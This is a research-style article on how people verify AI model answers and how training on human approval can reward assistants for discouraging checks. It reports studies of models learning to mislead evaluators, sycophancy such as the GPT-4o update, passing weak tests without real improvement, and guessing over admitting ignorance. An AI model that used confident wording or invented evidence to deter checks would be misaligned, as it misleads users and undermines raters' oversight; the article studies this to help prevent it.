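Developers encourage users to check answers by adding a notice that the assistant can make mistakes, warning about a particular claim, linking to sources or showing a confidence score. Some designs also make users answer a question themselves before they see the assistant's answer. Nearly all the experiments on these methods measured whether people accepted wrong answers, but few recorded whether anyone looked something up.

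### What people say they check

In Pyae's survey, 67.3% of respondents agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it. Respondents most often said they always verified output involving facts, numbers or work. But 36.6% said they always verified creative ideas, and it is hard to see what that would involve. Some respondents may have read the question loosely or wanted to seem careful, so the other figures may be too high as well. About three-quarters of the sample were in computing or engineering.

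Pyae also asked what would make people confident enough not to double-check. Respondents most often asked for sources. These respondents could treat a source as a reason not to check, although sources are supposed to help people check. Another respondent answered, "Nothing. This is an inherently probabilistic tool."

### General and specific warnings

A general warning is the easiest way to encourage checking, but it has the weakest evidence. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not significantly change how far medical students followed diagnostic advice.

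A longer reminder did better on one of two tasks in Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, which compared three ways of reducing overreliance. The 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw GPT-4o's advice and could change their answer. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it, because the model might not know the full context. Another group saw the model's least certain words highlighted, and a third got reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it.

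The table shows what people did on the LSAT questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

| | Plain advice | Reminder to verify | Uncertain words highlighted | Answer left implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |

Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice. The other two methods made people reject more wrong advice, but they may have made people reject more right advice too. None of the three clearly improved people's judgement on the jars.

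Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult other sources, so the reminder can only have made them think again. Participants also saw just four pieces of advice, too few for them to tire of a warning. The researchers suggest that over a longer period the reminder could cause alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually prove unfounded. They didn't test this, but it seems likely, because a reminder on every answer, like a hedge on every answer, doesn't show users which ones to check. The medical disclaimers that have largely disappeared from assistants' answers had the same weakness.

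A specific warning, such as "check the dosage in line 3", should stay effective longer because it appears only on some answers and shows the user where to look. The closest evidence is an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites. In it, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect its errors in three domains. The descriptions covered types of cases rather than individual lines.

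Bo and colleagues highlighted individual words to which the model had assigned a low probability. But a model can assign a low probability to the wording of a true statement and a high probability to a false number. A useful highlight would have to mark claims that may be false, which is harder to compute.

### Sources, explanations and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of sources from that of explanations. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from an AI that was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

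| What came with the AI's answer | Participants correct when the AI was right | Participants correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases. People caught the most errors when they had sources without an explanation, but they accepted fewer right answers than when they had both. On these averages, leaving out the explanation would improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 43% of the time. Most assistants explain their answers, and adding sources to an explanation helped people catch more errors and accept slightly more right answers.

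Sources also made people more confident than they should have been. When answers came with sources alone, participants still agreed with 68.2% of the wrong ones. Their average confidence on those questions was 5.43 out of 7, up from 4.92 when the answer came with nothing added.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers had not planned the contradictions or assigned them at random, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. Still, readers could find the Brazil error by dividing one population figure by the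 other. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting such contradictions, which would help when they are buried in a long answer.

### Links that few people open

In the same experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. On average, participants opened a source for about a quarter of the answers that had links, and they did not do so more often when the AI was wrong. When it was wrong, 37.0% of those who opened a source got the question right, compared with 24.2% of those who didn't. Most of those who opened a source still got the question wrong, even though the sources were real and mostly relevant.

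People may check more when someone is watching. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* also reports a smaller study in which 16 people talked through their thinking in front of a researcher. They opened sources 63.8% of the time.

People can click on sources much less often in ordinary searching. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI Overview, a summary above the search results, people clicked one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They also ended their browsing session more often when there was a summary (26% against 16%).

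These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and form of the query, but the summaries may still have appeared for questions that needed less reading. Many searches also have little at stake, and someone looking up an actor's age has no reason to open three sources.

That excuse is weaker when people have been told to judge an answer's accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to do this with nine assistants. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but clicked only about 12% of them and hovered over about 22%, though 12 students are too few for precise rates. Their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, including with assistants whose references the researchers had rated as poor.

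Professional researchers admit to similar habits. In a survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 respondents said they cite papers an AI suggests without reading them. Of 30 peer reviewers, 23 said they do not thoroughly check references. Readers of a published paper may assume that both the author and the reviewers have looked at its references.

A link that doesn't support the claim can be worse than no link. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* cites earlier research in which popular assistants often made statements that their sources did not support, and warns that junk or broken links might make an answer look more trustworthy. The dermatologists' results suggest that opening a misleading source can also leave a user more convinced.

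The most useful link leads to the line that settles the question. People interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* preferred to see excerpts from a source, which made checking easier. In the permit example, a link to the right line cut the cost of a check from $5 to 50 cents. Even if a confident tone has persuaded a user that the chance of error is only 2%, the user should then look, because the check still seems worth $3.20. The click rates show that many people won't look, perhaps because they never consider that the answer could be wrong.

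### Explanations that make checking cheap

Explanations made people accept more wrong answers in Kim's study, but fewer in some of the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Each maze had four possible exits, and the simulated AI picked the right one 80% of the time. It explained its choice by highlighting a route to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Solving a small maze takes about as much effort as following someone else's route, so the highlighted route saves little effort. A large maze is hard to solve, but checking whether the coloured line crosses a wall is fairly easy.

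The benefit disappeared when the AI gave the same route as a list of moves ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace for themselves. Checking was easiest when Vasconcelos and colleagues turned the line blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong answer, but it had only 15 people.

The two sets of results are compatible, because participants could check a highlighted route against the walls on the screen, whereas readers could check most of Kim's explanations only against facts they didn't have. The maze explanations also always showed the AI's mistake. An assistant that invents a reason for its answer gives the user no such visible mistake to find.

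The blue line is also limited because software that can tell where a route crosses a wall can reject the route without a person having to look. Where such software exists, letting it check the route is usually better.

### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematics has software of this kind. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he had found with Claude, was 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

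Running the Lean checker on a proof is routine, even when finding the proof was extremely hard. How confident the model sounded and whether it praised the user's question don't affect the result. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they wanted proved and that the proof adds no extra assumptions, but for a long proof this is far less work than reading it.

This kind of check doesn't work for most answers, because it needs an exact statement and fixed rules for deciding what follows from what. Whether applications close Friday depends on what the city decided, and reasoning alone can't establish that. A program can confirm that 30 days after May 1 is May 31, but it needs a reliable record to confirm that the city opened applications on May 1. People may not agree on what would make advice about a career or a treatment correct.

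Software can check parts of some ordinary answers. It can run code against tests, redo a calculation or confirm that a quotation appears on the cited page. An assistant could show the results and say which claims remain untested. For the loan calculator described earlier, the untested claims would include the interest formula.

### Making users answer first

Cognitive forcing interrupts people before they accept an answer, to make them think about it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the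 suggestion and its explanation immediately.

| When the AI named the wrong ingredient | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | 64% | 48% | – |
| Picked the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Forcing helped, but people who had it still did much worse on these meals than people with no AI. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that answering first works better than waiting. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

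When meals with right and wrong AI suggestions are counted together, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. If that is correct, forcing would improve overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. That estimate is rough, because a small change in the averages would change it a lot.

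Users' dislike of forcing is a problem for a company that wants people to keep using its product, but the evidence for that dislike is mixed. Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex. They also said they would be slightly less keen to use them often, but that difference was not significant (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5). The clearer result is that liking and trusting a design correlated with doing worse when the AI was wrong.

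When the suggestion was wrong, forcing significantly improved results on the full task only for people who enjoy demanding mental work. Both they and the other participants got better at picking out the ingredient.

People who answer a question before seeing the assistant's reply still often rely on it too much. Everyone in Bo's experiment answered first, yet those who got plain advice switched to wrong advice that contradicted their answer 56% of the time. Answering first also helps only when the user has some basis for an answer. Someone who has no idea when permit applications close gains little from guessing. A required step that opens the evidence, like the button that Liao and Sundar made some participants click, would help that user more.

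### Confidence indicators

The largest experiment in this area, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (October 2026), tested factuality indicators, which are features meant to help users judge whether an answer is true. Each of 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a confidence percentage, a speech bubble giving the same information as the label, icons for sources, icons combined with confident or doubtful wording, or no indicator.

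Confidence indicators changed people's impressions very little. On a five-point scale for accuracy, people rated answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. Right and wrong answers also scored 3.77 and 3.62 respectively, so the label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Both right and wrong answers were shown with high and low confidence, so the experiment can't show whether reliable labels would help. It does show that even a large difference in stated confidence, such as 85% against 30%, may not alarm people much.

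The type of indicator no longer affected trust once participants learned whether the answer was right, but by then they didn't need an indicator. A more serious limitation is that the experiment measured participants' impressions rather than whether they checked answers or what they decided.

One result suggests that an indicator can make people feel careful without helping them. Participants who saw source icons with confident or doubtful wording gave the highest ratings for having enough information to judge the answer, although they saw only a screenshot and couldn't open the sources. One answer wrongly gave a drug's starting dose as 500 mg instead of 100 mg. The doubtful wording for that answer said that not all sources agreed and recommended consulting a healthcare professional. A warning that named the starting dose would have shown a patient which number to compare with the prescription.

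People also interpret confidence labels differently. In interviews with eight AI users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One took high confidence to mean that the assistant had "double-checked", so for that user the label has the same effect as a false claim that the assistant had checked its answer.

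### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or have them developed, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency called automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it.

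The article covers only high-risk systems. These include many of the systems used to screen job applicants, mark exams, assess people's credit or decide who gets public benefits, and AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as lifts. It doesn't protect someone who asks a general chatbot about a permit deadline. Article 50, which applies more widely, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but knowing this doesn't help people decide which answers to check.

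An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Awareness alone is unlikely to achieve much. The physicians in the Pakistani trial did much worse when given faulty advice, despite their course on AI, and in the flight experiments, teaching people about automation bias didn't reduce their omission errors. Article 14 also calls for suitable interface tools, so providers can do more than display a notice. A recruitment system could, for example, ask the reviewer to assess an application before showing its own score, then link each reason for the score to the relevant line of the CV.

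## How training on user approval can reward deterrence

A developer can add links and warnings to an assistant's interface but unintentionally train the assistant to talk users out of using them. This can happen when the reward depends on people's approval, because people mark down errors they notice but usually approve answers whose errors they miss. The assistant can therefore gain approval by making fewer errors or by leading people to notice fewer of them.

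### Approval when raters check only some answers

Suppose a rater marks each answer as good or bad. The rater checks a share k of the answers, and checking a wrong answer reveals the error with chance q, as in the earlier model of checking. A wrong answer therefore wins approval with chance 1 − kq. If a share e of all answers are wrong, and the rater approves every right answer, total approval is

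(1 − e) + e(1 − kq) = 1 − ekq

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers about permit deadlines, 200 are wrong. A rater checks half of the answers, including 100 of the wrong ones, and spots 80% of the errors in those. The rater therefore finds 80 errors and approves the other 920 answers, or 92%. If more confident wording leads the rater to check only 20% of the answers, the rater checks 40 of the wrong ones, finds 32 errors and approves 968 answers, or 96.8%. Approval rises even though the answers are no more accurate.

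To achieve the same rise through accuracy alone, the developer would have to cut the error rate from 20% to 8%.

| | Error rate (e) | Share checked (k) | Chance that a check finds an error (q) | Approval | Unnoticed errors per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 50% | 80% | 92% | 120 |
| Fewer errors | 8% | 50% | 80% | 96.8% | 48 |
| Fewer checks | 20% | 20% | 80% | 96.8% | 168 |
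| Errors harder to find | 20% | 50% | 32% | 96.8% | 168 |

Approval is the same in the last three rows, but the rater misses 3.5 times as many errors in the rows with fewer or less effective checks as in the row with more accurate answers. Cutting e, k or q by 60% has the same effect on approval, so training may reduce whichever is easiest to reduce. The model needs current information to get more dates right, but it may need only a phrase such as "the city's official notice confirms it" to discourage a check.

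Fewer checks also weaken the reward for accuracy. Halving the error rate from 20% to 10% adds 4 points of approval when raters check half of the answers, but only 1.6 points when they check a fifth.

Nobody in this example wants to mislead anyone. The rater rejects every error they find, the developer rewards the replies the rater approves, and training makes such replies more common.

The calculation assumes that raters approve every right answer and every error they miss. Real raters also reject right answers for being rude, long or hard to follow, and they may like a reply better for including a link. Suppose a link leads raters to check 50% of answers instead of 20%, which lowers the assistant's overall approval by 4.8 points. The link would make up for this if it also raised approval of right answers by 6 points, say from 90% to 96%.

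The result differs when raters compare two replies. If both give the same wrong date, looking it up counts against both, so discouraging the check gives neither an advantage. But suppose a confident reply gives the wrong date and a hedged reply gives the right one. Suppose also that a check finds the error 80% of the time, that raters who find it always pick the hedged reply, and that the other raters pick the confident reply 60% of the time. If raters check half of these pairs, the wrong reply wins 36% of the comparisons. If they check only a fifth, it wins 50.4%, and the preference model starts to score the wrong reply higher.

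### How training amplifies a small advantage

Even a small difference in reward can change an assistant's behaviour considerably. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard formulation, training raises the reward while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. The ideal result multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, r is the reply's reward, and β is how strongly training pushes towards higher reward.

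Suppose that before training, 10% of a model's replies discourage checking, and each of these scores d higher than the other replies. Training then raises their share to 23% when βd is 1, 45% when it is 2 and 69% when it is 3. This can happen even if the model has no goal of avoiding scrutiny.

Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a trait more common exactly when replies with the trait have a higher average value of e^(βr) than replies without it, where r is the reward and β is how strongly training optimizes for it. When β is small, the trait becomes more common if replies with it have a higher average reward. When β is large, a few replies with extremely high rewards can make a trait more common even if replies with that trait have a lower average reward. This kind of training also has little effect on a trait that the original model almost never or almost always shows.

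The proof covers any measurable trait of a reply, but the researchers' experiments tested agreement with a user's false belief. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available preference models.

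Preference models gave replies that agreed with a mistake a higher average score than replies that corrected it on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and slightly more often after "Are you sure?" Generating several replies and keeping the one with the highest score made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, where corrections scored higher.

### Raters' dislike of hedging

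In 2024, Zhou and colleagues looked for the source of models' overconfidence by examining preference datasets that developers had used to train an open preference model. Raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text that expressed certainty. They also chose plain text slightly more often than text that expressed certainty, so they seem to have disliked doubt without particularly liking certainty. Some of the hedged replies may have been worse in other ways, which would be a good reason to reject them.

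The preference model was easier to test because the researchers could vary the wording alone. They gave it questions about capital cities, followed by openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86.

The same researchers also showed 25 people the beginnings of replies to difficult questions about capitals and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People chose to look it up about 90% of the time when the reply began with a hedge, and to rely on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain or certain. The participants saw no answers and did not look anything up, but the result suggests that raters were marking down the wording most likely to make users check.

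More recent preference models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the model that Zhou and colleagues had used and four models at or near the state of the art. All five scored a plain wrong answer higher than the same answer with a hedge in front. OpenAI's Model Spec does the opposite, ranking a hedged wrong answer above a confident one. When the researchers added a hedge to the right answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

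A preference model can also exaggerate what raters like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did. Both could make an answer harder to check, since a user can't easily look up a claim whose meaning is unclear.

Correcting one bias can create another. Developers had trained several of the newer models tested by Fein and colleagues not to favour long replies, and some of these models penalised length so much that they preferred short wrong answers to long right ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for length can cause training to reinforce related traits instead, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence. A developer who made replies shorter could therefore make them more likely to discourage checking without noticing.

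### Wrong answers that were harder to catch

These studies examined preferences and scores. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on such scores made real people worse at judging answers. They trained small models, now long out of date, on two tasks. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program.

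The evaluators were 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions and 10 experienced student programmers. They had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgements. The researchers used two preference models for the reading task. One was trained on judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models.

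| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, although the models' answers were hardly more accurate. In the reading task, evaluators accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers the models gave after training, more than they would have by guessing at random.

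The evaluators checked at least as much after training. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But their checks became less effective (in the formula, q fell but k did not), so the share of wrong programs they caught dropped from about 70% to 52%.

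The trained models invented more convincing evidence and made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for. Their programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. In one example, a wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

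A later attempt to replicate part of this work failed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the original code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The preference models were not given the passages at all. Under these conditions, the model could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward could not reflect whether its answers were correct.

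Chandna and colleagues repeated the version that used Chatbot Arena preferences with a newer model, giving both it and the preference model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain models on the other two versions. Roughly a third of the problems in the programming experiment were also cut short, a milder form of the same fault.

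*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they withheld the passage from the preference model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. Some raters do lack that time, but this doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer.

The two results fit the formula fairly well. If a rater can't check anything against the source, kq is close to zero, and greater accuracy brings almost no extra approval. When the preference model has access to the passage, more accurate answers get more approval. The original percentages are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary training does, but they show what can happen when raters can't check an answer.

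### Approval from users

Chandna and colleagues doubt that the original experiment is very informative about training on paid raters' judgements, but they accept that training on users' feedback has given assistants in real products an incentive to mislead.

Users are likely to be less reliable than paid raters, whom a developer can give instructions, sources and time to check. A user who asks when permit applications close usually doesn't know the date, and may click thumbs-up long before it turns out to be wrong. A reply may also confirm a user's own mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that preference models become more sycophantic when the people who write the questions also rate the replies, but they did not test this.

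In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a follow-up, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI said that all the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). The ratings may therefore not have been the only cause.

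OpenAI's usual checks before a release included small user trials, which also measured thumbs-up ratings. If a model has learned to please users in ways that hide its errors, a trial that counts approval may make it look better. A thumbs-down is still useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users can give one only for problems they notice.

The largest study of this question is *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations in which users could end up with distorted beliefs, adopt the assistant's value judgements, or hand over personal decisions to it. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. It arose mainly when Claude agreed with what users already believed, and next most often when Claude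 was unjustifiably precise about things nobody could know.

The researchers then examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

Approval also depended on whether users seemed to notice the harm. It was above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. The signs in this second group often included regret. The formula predicts this pattern if users who adopt a false belief don't know it is false.

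However, users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same message. People who seek reassurance may simply give more thumbs-ups. Users also choose which conversations to rate, so the sample differs from ordinary use.

A preference model may not reward behaviour that users rate highly. In one study, researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement and generated 32 replies to each. They then picked the best replies using a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Picking from more replies did not clearly change the share that took over the user's judgement. The preference model seems not to have copied users' apparent taste for such replies, but it did not reliably penalise them either. The AI model that classified the replies was inconsistent, which could have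 hidden a small effect in either direction.

None of this directly measures deterrence. An assistant can confirm a false belief without making the user less likely to look it up, and it can discourage the user from checking a correct answer. Wen and colleagues measured how much effort evaluators put into checking and found that it did not fall. A direct test would vary only the wording that might discourage checking, record which answers raters look up, and then train a model on their ratings. If k matters as the formula suggests, the trained model should use more of the wording that led raters to skip checks.

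### Automatic graders and mixed rewards

Developers now train assistants on more than approval. According to *Who's in Charge?*, they also use examples generated from written principles, although human feedback still plays a central role. For code and mathematics, the reward can come from tests or proof checkers, which a confident tone can't influence.

Adding a reward for accuracy reduces the incentive to deter checking but does not remove it. Suppose half of the reward comes from approval and half from a grader with the right answers. In the earlier example, cutting the share of answers users check from 50% to 20% raises the total reward by 2.4 points, while cutting the error rate from 20% to 8% raises it by 8.4 points. The second change earns 3.5 times as much as the first, whereas under approval alone they earned the same. But an assistant could still gain by doing both.

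An automatic grader can also miss errors. In Wen's programming experiment, a program set the reward during training by running only the two simplest tests for each problem, which were chosen to resemble the few simple tests that people wrote. The model learned to pass simple tests without getting better at the task. The program ran both tests every time, so k was 100%, but q was low because the tests missed many errors.

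Even a grader that always recognises the right answer can reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

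Suppose a user asks two models for the same 100 permit dates, and both get the same 70 right. For the other 30, one model answers "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 6 right. The model that guesses scores 76 against 70, but it also gives users 24 wrong dates. A developer who uses such scores to train models or choose between them will favour the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each reply looked like a correct one and gave the user no reason to check it.

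This incentive affects whether an assistant answers, not how confident it sounds. A grader that reads only the final answer gives "Friday" and "Probably Friday, but check the permit page" the same score, so it neither discourages nor rewards the second reply. If the rest of the reward comes from raters who dislike hedges, the assistant still scores higher with "Friday".

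## Training objectives that reward inviting checks

Training on raters' approval can reward an assistant for discouraging checks, because raters tend to approve the errors they miss. Developers can reduce the reward for hidden errors by scoring an answer against the truth, the sources it cites, or what happens to the user afterwards. Researchers have tried several such objectives, mostly on small models and narrow tasks.

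| Objective | What earns a reward | What gives the score |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Being right and stating a confidence that matches | An answer key |
| Listener-aware training | Sounding convincing when right and doubtful when wrong | An answer key and a model that plays the listener |
| Prover-verifier training | Correct solutions that a weaker checker accepts | An answer key and a smaller model |
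| Supported citations | Claims that the linked sources back up | A model that compares claims with sources |
| Hindsight feedback | Advice that still looks good after its results appear | A person or model that has seen the results |
| Confessions | Honest reports of shortcuts and failures | A grader that ignores how well the task went |

Each of these objectives rewards an assistant for something that should help get users to check the answers that need it. None rewards that result directly, and an assistant can earn some of the reward without helping.

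### Calibrated confidence

An answer key on its own gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, addressed this with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and states its confidence, and its reward is

a − (s − a)²

Here a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1.

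If a model's permit dates are right 60% of the time and its stated confidence is 95%, its reward is 0.9975 for each right date and −0.9025 for each wrong one, an average of 0.2375. With a stated confidence of 60%, the rewards are 0.84 and −0.36, an average of 0.36. Overstating confidence therefore reduces the model's average reward by about a third.

Under RLCR, a model that states its true chance of being right gets an average reward equal to the square of that chance, so it still gains by becoming more accurate. It also gains by learning which answers are doubtful. A model that is right 60% of the time gets an average of 0.36 if it states 60% for every answer. If it can tell that half of its answers are 90% likely to be right and the other half 30%, saying so raises the average to 0.45. RLCR therefore rewards a model more for stating confidence that helps users choose what to check than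 for putting the same hedge on every answer.

The formula needs its first term because, without it, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, could teach larger models to do this. A logarithmic penalty, another common way to score confidence, causes the same problem even with the first term, because the penalty has no upper limit. The model that is right 60% of the time would then average about −0.07 for honest answers, but could score zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

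The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

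| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the gap between stated confidence and accuracy on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions it halved the gap to 21 points, which is still large for a user who trusts the stated confidence. Prompting helped much less. Asking the model trained only for correctness to reason about its uncertainty reduced its gap on familiar questions from 37 points to 34.

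The RLCR model's confidence scores are also less useful for choosing what to check than a calibration error of 3 points suggests. Given one right and one wrong answer, the model was more confident in the right one about 69% of the time, while the model trained only for correctness did no better than chance. Even with the RLCR model, a user who checked only the low-confidence answers would miss many errors.

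Several papers from 2026 try to improve on RLCR. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* points out that RLCR learns only from the confidence values a model states during training. If the model nearly always says 95%, training can seldom reward 60%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* avoids written numbers and trains a separate readout of the model's confidence, which an interface would have to pass on to the user.

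*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a reward that depends on how sure the model must be before it answers. With a target of t, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t, and declining to answer scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. Adding up this score over every possible target and doubling the total gives exactly the RLCR reward, so RLCR in effect trains for all targets at once.

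An explicit confidence target can be set to match the stakes. In the original permit example, a $5 check is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong date is above about 3%, so the target should be about 97%. A model that is 90% sure of the date would lose about 0.07 on average by answering, so it should decline to answer. The permit user would be better off with the tentative date and a link to the city's page, but this score doesn't separately reward that response.

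All these rewards depend on an answer key. If the key contains last year's permit dates, the model learns to be confident in them. The rewards score only the stated confidence or the decision to answer, so an assistant could report 60% confidence in a date and then write three paragraphs that make it sound certain.

### Whether a listener is convinced

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tried to make the training objective cover the wording of answers as well. They had one model answer 10,000 trivia questions ten times each, and a second model, acting as a listener, accept or reject each reply. They told the listener to ignore what it knew and deleted the answer from each reply, so that it had to judge by how confident the rest sounded.

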